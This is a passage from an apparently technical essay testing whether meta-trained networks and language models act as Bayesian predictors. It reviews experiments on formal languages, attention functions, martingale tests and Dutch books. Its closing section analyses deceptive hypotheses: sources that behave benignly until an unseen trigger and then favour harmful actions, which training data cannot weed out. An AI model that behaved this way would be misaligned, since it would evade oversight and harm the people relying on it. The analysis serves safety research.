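Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) propose in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that meta-training gives the network useful circuits, such as counters, which later training can reach in a few steps. Distinguishing this explanation from a distilled prior requires data consistent with several rules.

Suppose the examples are a, aa and aaa. They might come from a language of all strings of a's, with a probability of ½ of stopping after each letter, or from a language of just these three strings, all equally likely. The examples have a probability of ½ × ¼ × ⅛ = 1/64 under the unlimited language and 1/27 under the finite one. If the prior favours the unlimited language by 10 to 1, the posterior still favours it by 4.2 to 1, and the probability that the next string is aaaa is about 5%. If the prior favours the finite language by 10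 to 1, the probability is about 0.25%. A learner that follows its prior should therefore generalise differently when these odds are reversed.

Goodale and colleagues reversed the preference for simple rules using 5,000 languages whose rules took between 0 and 100 bits to write down. They meta-trained some LSTMs mostly on the simple languages and others mostly on the complex ones. Both groups then learned new languages much better than LSTMs without meta-training, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The test languages were all unlimited, so a learner that preferred complex rules should have done worse. However, complexity has no upper limit, so the 100-bit cap made the reversed preference one for medium complexity, as Goodale and colleagues acknowledge.

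In their other main experiment, they meta-trained each network on a single language, such as aⁿbⁿcⁿ (some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's). The symbols changed from round to round, so the network could not memorise particular strings. Networks meta-trained on one language that requires counting or other unbounded memory learned different languages at least as well as networks meta-trained on 5,000 languages. Meta-training on a language that requires only fixed memory, such as aⁿ, gave no consistent benefit.

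A prior with all its weight on aⁿbⁿcⁿ gives any set of aⁿbⁿ strings probability zero, so it cannot explain why the networks learned languages like aⁿbⁿ quickly. A counter would help with both aⁿbⁿcⁿ and aⁿbⁿ. A mechanism can therefore be enough to produce the improvement, but this does not rule out that a network meta-trained on thousands of languages also acquires some preferences.

Goodale and colleagues also repeated the meta-training with gated recurrent units (GRUs), relatives of the LSTM that earlier work had found unable to count, and the GRUs did not improve. This is weaker evidence, because a network that cannot count could not follow a prior over counting languages, although it might still have improved on the languages that need no counting. Goodale and colleagues did not look inside the LSTMs for counters, so the mechanism is inferred only from behaviour.

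### How long the bias lasts

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, object that MAML changes only the network's initial weights. When the network later learns a language, it minimises the ordinary log loss, which includes no term for the probability of a rule under the prior. This could matter because, as Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) showed in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, the correct solution for one simple formal language is not an optimum of the usual objectives, even with common weight penalties or early stopping. It becomes an optimum when the objective is minimum description length, which counts the bits needed to describe the network as well as the data.

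Requiring a prior to appear in the objective seems too strict a definition. Feder and Urbanke's transformers were also trained without such a term, and they matched the mixture predictor closely. The relevant criterion is whether the whole procedure, from examples to prediction, behaves as the prior requires, a possibility Well and colleagues also consider.

For linear regression there is a case in which it does. Grant and colleagues showed in 2018 that MAML can then amount to learning a Gaussian prior centred on the initial weights. With one weight, let w₀ be its initial value and ŵ the value that fits the data best. After k steps of gradient descent, the weight is

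wₖ = (1 − c)ᵏ · w₀ + [1 − (1 − c)ᵏ] · ŵ,

where c depends on the step size and the data. The Bayesian estimate is also a weighted average of w₀ and ŵ, so (1 − c)ᵏ is the share that belongs to the prior. If c is 0.1, this share is 53% after 6 steps and 0.3% after 55. Under Bayes' rule, the prior loses influence only as new data arrive. Here it also loses influence with every further pass over the same data.

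Well and colleagues found this pattern in the language experiments, where the theorem's assumptions do not hold. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 passes through the data when the network had ten strings to learn from, and after 15 when it had 100. Well and colleagues continued training one of the 40 published networks to 55 passes. Training loss kept falling while the loss on a million test strings rose, and they report such overfitting in all 56 languages. The overfitting was hard to see in languages where the test strings mostly repeated the training strings. For example, in the language whose strings are a power-of-two number of a's, a and aa made up nearly 96% of the test set.

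With ten strings, each pass is a single update, so 55 passes go far beyond the 20 updates at which meta-training stopped. The result shows that the network's bias depends on the training schedule, whereas the posterior from ten strings does not. It does not show that the network lacked a suitable bias after 6 passes.

In the other test, Well and colleagues trained the network on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ for only as long as McCoy and Griffiths had, then checked for each n up to 1,000 whether it predicted the end of the string at the right place.

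| Training strings | aⁿbⁿ: longest n in training | aⁿbⁿ: largest n correct | aⁿbⁿcⁿ: longest n in training | aⁿbⁿcⁿ: largest n correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 51 | 8 | 21 |
| 100 | 9 | 39 | 11 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 | 20 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 42 | 27 | 66 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 | 30 | 82 |

Beyond these lengths, the network always ended the string too early. Yang and Piantadosi's learner found the exact rule for both languages, which works for every n. Well and colleagues attribute the earlier impression that the two learners were equal to the 25-string score, which was perfect for the network on both languages after 1,000 examples. That score requires some extrapolation, since for aⁿbⁿ it covers n up to 25 and the longest training string had n = 16. Getting from 4 to 51 also takes far more than memorisation. But the network behaves like an imprecise counter, and training it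 on 10,000 times as many examples did not extend its range on aⁿbⁿ.

The network has excess loss on common strings as well as rare ones. The best possible loss on aⁿbⁿ is 0.273 nats per token, and the network's loss after 1,000 examples was 0.306, which adds 0.23 nats for a string of average length. Strings with n above 38 make up only about 2 in 10 million, so nearly all of this excess must come from common ones. A Bayesian learner that had identified the rule from 1,000 examples would have almost no excess loss on them.

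McCoy and Griffiths gave feedback on a draft of this critique but do not seem to have published a reply. In *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) later gave a fuller account of where the bias lies. They suggest that it lies partly in how meta-training arranges the weights that the network can reach from its starting point. One of their tests uses sequences that alternate two numbers, such as 5 42 5 42. After a single update on 100 sequences, meta-trained transformers reproduced the right distribution almost perfectly, with an average score of 1.00, while randomly initialised ones reached 0.06 after five updates.

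Tenenbaum and McCoy then added the weights of the copies trained on the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 6) and subtracted those of the copy trained on (2, 5). The result was a working network for (1, 6), a pair it had never trained on. So the bias is more than a single favourable guess. But one sequence is enough to identify a pair, so the relative probabilities in the prior make no difference. The experiment shows that the network has learned which rules are possible, but not that it has learned how probable each one is.

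### The same meta-training in different architectures

If meta-training replaces a network's own bias, networks with different architectures should become alike. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* by meta-training 430 networks with a version of MAML that also learns the step sizes. They used four types of network: fully connected, convolutional, LSTM and transformer.

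In their simplest task, networks had to learn a logical rule about 16 objects, such as "red and striped", from a few labelled examples. The objects came as images or as strings of bits. With five examples and random initial weights, the networks' accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 63.5% to 73.4%. After meta-training, a single step gave between 82.3% and 85.8%. With 15 examples, meta-training reduced the gap between the best and worst networks from 4.9 points to 1.0, partly because all the networks came closer to 100%. The worst network made 1.5 times as many errors as the best before meta-training and 1.3 times as many after.

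Recognising handwritten characters left larger differences. The networks had to tell apart 20 characters from new alphabets after five examples of each.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-trained on all 30 alphabets | Meta-trained on 12 ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
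| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

Meta-training raised the transformer from near chance to almost the level of the convolutional network. The gap between them returned when the meta-training alphabets were all ancient. The number of alphabets did not cause this, because the transformer still scored 89.6% with only five European ones. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, and this built-in symmetry helps with any alphabet, whereas the transformer had to learn a substitute from its training tasks.

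The effect of meta-training far from the training tasks is clearest in the third task. The networks had to infer a function x mod m, the remainder when x is divided by m, from slightly noisy values for x between 0 and 99. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained them on m from 1 to 20 and tested them on m from 21 to 40. With all 100 values as examples, every architecture had an average squared error of at most 0.2 on the training moduli. On the new moduli, the error ranged from 52 for a fully connected network to 113 for an LSTM. Networks with random initial weights did better after ten steps, with errors between 22 and 49.

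An installed prior would produce roughly this result, which Bencomo and colleagues call a catastrophic failure to generalise. Because the values are noisy, Bayes' rule still settles on whichever training modulus fits best. For a true modulus of 21, the best fit is 20, with an error of about 38. For 30 it is 15, with an error of 101, and for 40 it is 20, with an error of 160. The two LSTM averages, 92 and 113, are in this range, and one LSTM's plotted predictions resemble the training moduli. The fully connected and convolutional networks had errors of only about 55, so they probably weren't predicting from the best-fitting training modulus. After the same meta-training, the architectures agreed on familiar moduli but differed on distant ones.

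When Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained networks on odd moduli up to 40 and tested them on even ones, the errors were about 1 to 2. A predictor confined to odd moduli would have an error of about 38 for a true modulus of 20, because the best modulus available to it is 21. The prior that describes these networks' behaviour therefore includes the even moduli between the odd ones, although the designers gave those no weight. The regression networks trained on long task lists filled the gaps in their training prior in a similar way. In the other modulus experiment, however, the prior did not extend to moduli above 20.

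### Telling an installed prior from a learned skill

Familiar tasks cannot settle the question, since a few examples usually outweigh any reasonable prior. A better test changes only the prior. Bayes' rule adds the prior log odds to the evidence, so reversing a 10 to 1 preference between two rules should shift the network's log odds by ln 100, or 4.6 nats, after any examples that both rules allow. A counter in the network would make some rules easier to learn, but would not by itself produce this constant shift. Goodale and colleagues came closest to such a test, but they compared average scores rather than the odds between particular rules.

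A network with an installed prior should also make the mistakes that the prior implies on out-of-family sources, whatever its architecture. The prior's influence should weaken with more examples, but not with more training on the same examples. Feder and Urbanke's transformers, which learn in context, made the predicted mistakes on relabelled sequences. Among networks with meta-trained initial weights, only the LSTMs have so far made such mistakes, on distant moduli, and they matched the predictions only roughly. Networks with meta-trained initial weights also lose their bias when training continues.

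## How language models continue improbable text

Most experiments so far used coins, Markov chains, regression tasks or formal languages, and it is unclear how far the results apply to natural language. A language model that keeps applying its prior should treat a strange sentence as evidence about the kind of text it belongs to, and continue it accordingly. If architecture determines the continuation, two models with different architectures should continue the sentence differently even after training on the same text. A model that weighs several priors should make a prediction between those the priors imply.

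Nobody can check these expectations directly, because computing the mixture predictor for English would require a list of all the sources that produce English text, their prior weights, and the probability each assigns to every possible passage. Counting how often passages occur in the training text doesn't help either, because most passages of more than a few words occur there once or never. Researchers therefore compare a language model with simpler predictors, or change its architecture and retrain it on the same text. They can also test conditions that a Bayesian predictor must meet whatever its prior.

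### When the last word does not fit

What does a network predict after "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate"? Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, studied beginnings like this one, in which only the last word is out of place. They divide a beginning into its last word L and the words G before it, and call it surprising if

p(L|G) < ε, while p(L) > τ and p(Gᵢ|G₁…Gᵢ₋₁) > τ for each earlier word Gᵢ.

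Here p is the network's own probability, and ε and τ are thresholds. In the natural-language tests, ε was 1/198 and L was one of the 198 most common tokens. This threshold is about half a per cent, so some of these beginnings were only mildly odd. The tests with artificial languages were stricter because the rules forbid the last symbol at that point, so the whole beginning had zero probability.

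Bau and Andreas compared the networks' next-word predictions with four simple predictors. The local predictor uses only the last word, so after "ate" it expects whatever usually follows "ate". The global predictor ignores the last word and averages over the words v that could have stood in its place:

P_global(x) = Σᵥ P(v|G) · P(x|G,v).

The other two combine these predictions. Linear interpolation takes a weighted average, λ·P_local + (1 − λ)·P_global. Log-linear interpolation multiplies powers of the two probabilities and rescales the products to sum to one. Suppose three continuations have probabilities 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01 under the local predictor and 0.01, 0.20 and 0.79 under the global one. An equal average gives 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. Log-linear interpolation with both exponents at ½ gives 0.24, 0.53 and 0.24. The second continuation is now the most probable because neither predictor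 gives it a very low probability.

The networks were one- or two-layer GRUs and two- or four-layer transformers, trained on English, Finnish, Mandarin Chinese and random regular languages (formal languages that need only fixed memory). The local predictor matched them better in English and the regular languages, and the global predictor did in Finnish and Chinese. Interpolating between the two predictors often came much closer than either alone, and the log-linear version was consistently slightly better than the linear one. In several cases it predicted a network's output almost as well as a second network trained on the same data from a different random start.

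Part of this advantage is automatic. Both interpolations include the local and global predictors as special cases, and Bau and Andreas chose the weights that best fitted the test contexts, so interpolation could not do worse than either predictor. The log-linear formula's small lead over the linear one is also weak evidence, because it has two adjustable exponents and the linear formula has only one weight. This matters because the linear formula is closer to Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian mixture predictor that gave some probability to "ate" being a misprint and some to its starting a new clause would average the two predictions, as linear interpolation does, rather than multiply them.

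They also prove that log-linear interpolation is to be expected in a simple class of models that add separate scores for G, for L and for the two together. The proof assumes that the next word can be predicted almost as well from G alone, or from L alone, as from both. If ε now stands for the average difference in predicted probability between using one and using both, and λ for the strength of the penalty on large parameters, the error of the interpolation is below e^(4ε/λ) − 1. This bound is uninformative when ε is more than about 17% of λ, because it then exceeds 1.

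A further experiment by Bau and Andreas comes closer to testing for a prior. They trained networks on text in which some words had been randomly replaced. When such replacements are common, a word that doesn't fit is more likely to be one of them, so Bayes' rule gives more weight to the global prediction. In the regular languages, the networks moved only slightly towards the global predictor. In the natural languages, they moved as much towards a predictor that ignores context as towards the global one, so they may just have learned to rely less on context. Randomly switching off parts of the network's internal state during training instead favoured the local predictor.

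These networks were tiny by current standards, and the English ones learned from only 20,000 sentences. Evidence from larger models concerns a different kind of conflict. For instance, Tong and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B copes with a misused arithmetic symbol if the examples misuse it consistently. The model can use many examples to resolve that conflict, so the result doesn't show whether the log-linear formula describes a large model's next word after a single surprise.

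### Two attention functions on the same text

If a change of architecture barely affects predictions on familiar text but strongly affects them elsewhere, the training text cannot have determined those other predictions. Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026), in *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, made such a change to a 124-million-parameter model of the GPT-2 type. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which are separate attention calculations running side by side. An ordinary head converts its scores zᵢ for the visible tokens into weights with the softmax function, and the alternative is a sigmoid:

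softmax: aᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)  sigmoid: aᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(zᵢ − log t))),

where t is the number of visible tokens. Softmax weights always sum to one, so tokens compete. Suppose one token among 100 has a score of 5 and the rest have 0. Both functions give it a weight of 0.60. If a second token also scores 5, the softmax weight of the first drops to 0.38, while its sigmoid weight stays at 0.60.

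The five configurations had 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 sigmoid heads in every layer. Kang, Thukral and Kim trained each with five random seeds on the same web text in the same order, then measured perplexity on 15 other kinds of text without further training. The table shows some of the averages. The last column gives the gap between the best and worst configurations in log loss.

| Text | 0 sigmoid heads | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | Gap (nats per token) |
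|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, as in training | 21.26 | 21.26 | 21.37 | 21.49 | 21.79 | 0.025 |
| Scientific preprints | 104.98 | 100.84 | 99.50 | 92.44 | 76.86 | 0.312 |
| Computer code | 14.40 | 13.58 | 13.77 | 12.23 | 11.67 | 0.210 |
| Tweets | 133.65 | 138.60 | 140.10 | 146.70 | 152.92 | 0.135 |
| Reddit posts | 38.27 | 38.17 | 38.14 | 38.38 | 39.39 | 0.032 |
| News | 24.47 | 24.57 | 24.75 | 24.79 | 24.81 | 0.014 |

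Softmax is better than sigmoid on web text, by at most 2.5%, but sigmoid is better on scientific preprints, where the difference is 37%. Kang, Thukral and Kim conclude that training masks a built-in preference, which reappears on unfamiliar text much as a prior has more influence when evidence is weak.

The data partly support this. The attention function clearly matters more on most of the unfamiliar text, but comparing the gaps in perplexity points (28 on preprints and 0.53 on web text) exaggerates how much more. Perplexity is the exponential of log loss, so the same difference in log loss produces a larger perplexity gap on text that is harder to predict. In log loss, the gap on preprints is about 13 times the gap on web text, and biomedical papers are the only other domain where the ratio exceeds ten. In four of the 15 domains (news, novels, everyday dialogue and a set of passages that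 test long-range context), the gap is smaller than on web text.

Like the choice of attention function, the random seed matters more on unfamiliar text. The standard deviation across seeds is at most 0.3% of perplexity on web text, but it reaches 8% on tweets and 11% on preprints. Whatever the training text does not determine seems to vary more on text unlike it, as the second view would predict.

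Evidence that a specific preference returns is weaker. Kang, Thukral and Kim report that a single axis explains 78.3% of the variance between domains. It runs from short informal text, which favours softmax, to long technical text, which favours sigmoid. But there are only five configurations, and they have a natural order, so one dominant trend is not very surprising. Two domains also depart from the pattern. In one, a set of conversations about feelings on the softmax side of the axis, the model with only softmax heads was the worst of the five.

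The experiment also does not show which configuration follows the intended prior, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts the text, not how closely it matches the mixture predictor. A model could predict preprints better by departing from the prior that its web text implies. The experiment covered only one model size, one training corpus and one pair of functions.

### A condition that does not depend on the prior

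After one head, the two-coin mixture predictor gives heads a probability of 0.68. Suppose it now generates the next toss itself. With probability 0.68 it generates a head, and its prediction rises to 0.765. With probability 0.32 it generates a tail, and its prediction falls to 0.5. The average is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, the same as before. A predictor cannot learn anything about the coin from tosses it made up, so on average its prediction should stay where it was. This is the martingale property. For a history h and any number k of generated tosses g₁…gₖ, it requires

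E[ m(x | h, g₁…gₖ) ] = m(x|h).

The property holds for every prior over coins, so researchers can test it without knowing the prior. For the same reason, a model that passes the test could be following any such prior.

A model can also fail the test without breaking Bayes' rule. The property follows from exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations carries no information. A Bayesian predictor whose prior includes coins that change their bias partway through can fail, because it may expect later tosses to differ from earlier ones. Such changes are common in natural text, so a language model that fails may be treating the prompt as ordinary text, in which order matters.

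Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, introduced the test for language models and applied it to six of them, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. The models saw 50 coin tosses and generated more. Most models stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference predictor over 25 generated tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but departures were more frequent over 100. Every model tested on numbers from a normal distribution except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on short runs. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They put most weight on short runs because small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of a lapse at each toss will have at least one lapse in 22% of runs of 25 tosses and 63% of runs of 100.

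More recent models show a similar drift on ordinary questions, but it fades. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with the earlier answers in the context. Before each answer, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each option. In their example from Llama, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the shift disappeared when the context began with five answers that the model had given independently.

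As Kim and colleagues point out, a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. Predictions could drift up after some answers and down after others, and the two would cancel. Even satisfying the property exactly would mean little here, since a model that just repeated the frequencies of its earlier answers would do so. On commonsense questions, Llama's accuracy was 50% when Kim and colleagues took its answer from the repeated sequence and 78% when it answered once in the normal way. The instruction to keep answering may explain part of this gap, but if the settled probabilities represent the model's true belief, as Kim and colleagues suggest, that belief is less accurate than the one it started with.

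### How much the violations cost

An exchangeable Bayesian predictor must also give the same prediction whatever the order of the examples. Language models don't, but Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, a preprint mostly by researchers at the company Hassana Labs, argue that this matters only as far as it raises the log loss. After 256 coin tosses, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B cost 0.020 bits more than those of a Bayesian reference, and the predictions of Qwen2.5-14B cost 0.011 bits more. (They first mixed each prediction with 1% of a fair coin, to rule out extreme values.)

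After so many tosses, though, almost any reasonable prior gives the same prediction as the frequency of heads, so short sequences are more informative. Chlon and colleagues compared the models with two priors over all possible biases. After four heads in a row, a uniform prior gives another head a probability of 0.83, while a prior with more weight on strongly biased coins gives 0.90. On sequences of four tosses, averaged over different orders, both models were closer to the second prior, by 0.017 and 0.013 bits. This is one of the few results about which prior a language model uses, and the difference is small. For sequences drawn from four possible symbols, it was smaller still, and its direction differed between the two models.

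Making a model's predictions less sensitive to the order of examples can make them worse. Chlon and colleagues renumbered the positions in the 7B model's prompt so that every example had the same position. The effect of order on its predictions fell by a factor of 21, but its log loss rose from 0.616 to 0.636. A model that comes closer to meeting a Bayesian condition therefore doesn't necessarily come closer to the Bayesian prediction.

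Like any argument from expected loss, theirs also does not cover orderings too rare to affect the average.

### Beliefs that a model states

Researchers can also write a prior into the prompt and ask the model for the posterior. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, all with made-up names so that they could not have appeared in the models' training data. The prompt contained the prior, the probability of each measurement for each class and the results so far. Five models that answered immediately ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. When three of the models could reason in text first, their answers came close to the exact posterior. On a harder version that has no exact formula, Gemini 2.5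 Pro made up simulation results until it had access to Python. It then ran real simulations and matched the Bayesian agent.

The models did well on these unfamiliar problems by writing out Bayes' rule and calculating. This is evidence that they can apply a prior they have been told, but not that their next-token predictions follow one. Their failure without reasoning is more relevant to next-token prediction, although reporting a posterior in numbers is a different task from continuing a text as that posterior implies.

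A model's stated probabilities also depend on the conversation. Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets at the model's probabilities that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite, betting on both costs 1.10 and returns exactly 1. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule produced Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single conversation, the share was 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A single fixed prior would give consistent answers in both settings.

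Larger models do better on some of these tests. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that more capable pretrained models update their probabilities more consistently with the theorem. But *Latent Coherence* (2026) found that coherence varied 4.5-fold among seven frontier models, and that the persistent failures were unrelated to how long a model reasoned.

Irrelevant information can make language models' forecasts less consistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models to forecast stock returns and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against them. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase this profit tenfold. Under Bayes' rule, neither such details nor the unusually long inputs that disrupted Pathak and colleagues' small transformers should make a difference.

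## How much weight a deceptive hypothesis receives

Giving a hypothesis the wrong weight usually just makes a network's predictions less accurate. The error is more serious when the hypothesis is deceptive, because the training data give no evidence against it and its predictions later become harmful.

### Why past data leave the odds unchanged

Let b be a benign source and T a set of trigger histories, none of which occurs in training. A source d is deceptive relative to b if

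P(x|h,d) = P(x|h,b) for every token x and every history h that has not yet reached T,

and if, on histories in T, d gives a harmful continuation a much higher probability than b does. The definition concerns predictions only. It does not require d to have goals, or to describe someone who has them.

A source's probability for a whole history is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens. The two sources therefore give the same probability to every history up to and including the first trigger, and Bayes' rule leaves their odds where they started:

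w(d|h) / w(b|h) = [w(d) · P(h|d)] / [w(b) · P(h|b)] = w(d) / w(b).

Ordinary wrong hypotheses lose almost all their weight during training. One that predicts worse than b by just 0.001 nats per token loses a factor of e^1000 in weight relative to b over a million tokens. The deceptive source d loses no weight relative to b, so the prior decides what the mixture predictor does at the first trigger. It follows b if the prior favours b by a million to one, but if the prior favours d by a thousand to one, it follows d no matter how much benign data came before.

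Any sufficiently rich mixture contains such pairs. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study the mixture of all computable predictors, which gives shorter programs more weight. For every predictor, they construct a twin that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, and then pursues a goal. The twin's program needs extra instructions for the event, the goal and one number used in the search for a policy. If these take k bits, the twin has at least 2^(−k) times the weight of the original, both before and after training. More data only make simple unprecedented events scarcer, and the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

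For k = 20, the ratio is about one in a million, which the examples below use for illustration. Twenty bits are less than three characters of program text, so a single twin would probably have far less weight than this, but the mixture contains a great many twins with different events and goals.

### What the exact mixture guarantees

Recall that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any source s in it by at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of s. The reason is that s contributes one term to the mixture's probability for a history, so m(h) ≥ w · P(h|s). If s generates the data, taking logarithms and averaging over its histories gives

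Σₜ E[ KL( P(·|hₜ,s) ‖ m(·|hₜ) ) ] = E[ ln( P(h|s) / m(h) ) ] ≤ ln(1/w),

where hₜ is the history before token t. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, discusses this guarantee, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1970s. For w = 2^−20, the limit is 13.9 nats in total.

If s starts with a weight of 2^−20, the mixture can still make a serious error. Suppose s is deterministic and the mixture gives the correct token a probability of only 1 in 1,000, with the rest on a harmful one. When the correct token appears, the posterior weight of s rises by a factor of 1,000, which can happen twice before the weight reaches its maximum of 1. The bound allows both errors and does not restrict when they occur, so both could fall on triggers. If the first leads to an irreversible action, accurate predictions afterwards are little help.

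The bound also holds only on average. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a two-source example in which the total divergence has probability δ of exceeding an amount that grows with the square of ln(1/δ).

A more useful bound starts from the present history. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* relates later errors to the probabilities that the source and the predictor give to the continuation, rather than to the whole sequence. Since the posterior weights act as a new prior, the expected future divergence is at most ln(1/w(s|h)). If the deceptive source has 2^−20 of the posterior weight and the benign source has the rest, this is about a millionth of a nat. If the deceptive source has a thousand times the weight of the benign one, it is 6.9 nats. The exact mixture is therefore safe at a trigger when the benign source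 dominates the prior, and the general bound of 13.9 nats understates how safe it is.

### What remains of the guarantee for a network

Let q be a network's predictions, and let ε be its expected KL divergence from the mixture predictor, summed over the whole sequence. By the loss decomposition, ε is also the network's excess log loss. For any one sequence, write D for the sum of the divergences KL(m(·|hₜ) ‖ q(·|hₜ)). D is never negative, and sequences from source s make up a share w of the data, so

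w · E[D | source s] ≤ E[D] = ε, and therefore E[D | source s] ≤ ε/w.

With ε = 0.01 nats and w = 2^−20, the limit is about 10,500 nats. It is this large because it grows in proportion to 1/w, whereas the limit on the exact mixture's error grows only with log(1/w).

This inequality bounds the network's distance from the mixture, and not its log loss on tokens from s. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, bound the excess log loss as well. It is at most

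[e/(e−1)] · [ln(1/w) + ε/w], with e = 2.718…,

or about 16,600 nats here. The same number limits the network's total squared error. A single prediction can have a squared error of at most 2, so the limit excludes nothing at all in sequences of up to about 8,300 predictions.

Li and Teng show that the dependence on ε/w is unavoidable, so a cleverer proof would not help much. They choose a deterministic source whose opening has very low probability q₀ under the mixture, and replace the N predictions after that opening with coin flips. Each replacement adds at most 0.69 nats of loss, and only on a share q₀ of sequences, so the average loss rises by at most 0.69 · q₀ · N. If q₀ is 2^−20, about 15,000 consecutive predictions can be replaced while raising the average loss by no more than 0.01 nats. The network could instead assign 99% probability to a wrong token each time. This adds up to 4.6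 nats per prediction, so the same limit allows about 2,300 such predictions.

Average test scores would not reveal the problem. The network's expected log loss over sources drawn from the intended prior exceeds the mixture predictor's by exactly ε. With 2^20 equally likely sources, an excess loss of 10,500 nats on one source and none on the others would average only about 0.01 nats.

Li and Teng's results also suggest a partial remedy, training more often on rare sources that matter. If one such source makes up 1% of the training sequences and ε stays at 0.01, the bound on the excess log loss falls from 16,600 nats to 8.9, and the new bound doesn't depend on the source's original weight. Alternatively, the designer could minimise the average of a higher power of the sequence loss, which replaces ε/w in the bound with a root of a similar ratio. Training more often on a rare source requires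 samples from it. For a deceptive hypothesis, the designer would have to know its triggers well enough to generate them, and a designer who could do that would already have removed much of the danger.

For a source outside the mixture, such as a fair coin when the mixture contains only biased ones, there may be no bound even for the exact predictor. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a harsher case, in which the predictor must guess a single bit at each step. One can construct a sequence that always continues with the bit to which the predictor assigns less probability. The predictor is then wrong every time, although one of two constant guesses, all zeros or all ones, would be right at least half the time.

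### The weight a single prediction implies

The bounds leave room for large errors without showing what one would look like. Consider an unsampled history at which the benign hypothesis gives a harmful action a probability of 0.01 and the deceptive one gives it 0.99. The deceptive hypothesis has an intended weight of 2^−20, the benign one has the rest, and the earlier data have not changed this. The mixture predictor's answer is

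0.01 + 0.98 × 2^−20 ≈ 0.0100009.

Suppose the network answers 0.30. The effective weight of the deceptive hypothesis is the weight at which a mixture of the two would give the same answer:

w_eff = (0.30 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01) ≈ 0.296.

This is about 310,000 times the intended weight. The network's expected extra loss at this history is 0.31 nats, but if the history has a probability of one in a billion, this adds only 0.0000000003 nats to the average training loss. The table shows other answers the network might give.

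| Network's probability of the harmful action | Effective weight | Extra loss at this history (nats) | Added to the average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −0.005 | 0.002 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.01 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.30 | 0.296 | 0.31 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.99 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The training loss hardly distinguishes effective weights of 0, 0.296 and 1 on the deceptive hypothesis, and nothing in it favours an error in the dangerous direction. A network could equally output 0.01, as if the deceptive hypothesis had no weight. That output would be slightly safer than the mixture predictor's.

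Feder and Urbanke's two-coin transformer allows a similar calculation. Its regret after 256 tosses of the 0.4 coin was consistent with a predicted probability of about 0.212. If that prediction is treated as a mixture of the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, it implies a weight of 2% on the 0.8 coin. The exact posterior weight after a typical history of this kind is about 10⁻³¹. The network's prediction was close to the Bayesian one, but because the exact weight is so small, the implied weight was still too high by some 29 orders of magnitude.

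### What an effective weight cannot show

An effective weight is unique only for a fixed pair of hypotheses that make different predictions. The transformer's prediction fits a 2% weight on the 0.8 coin, but it also fits a 6% weight on a coin with bias 0.4 and none on the 0.8 coin. Similarly, the answer of 0.30 need not involve the deceptive hypothesis. The same answer results from a weight of 0.592 on a third, uninformed hypothesis that gives the harmful action a probability of 0.5, with no weight on the deceptive one.

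Further predictions can separate the two explanations if the network updates the weights it gives the hypotheses. Suppose the harmful action occurs once and the same choice comes up again. A mixture of the benign and deceptive hypotheses now assigns the harmful action a probability of 0.97, while a mixture of the benign and uninformed hypotheses assigns it 0.49. If the network assigns it 0.30 again, it is not updating either mixture by Bayes' rule.

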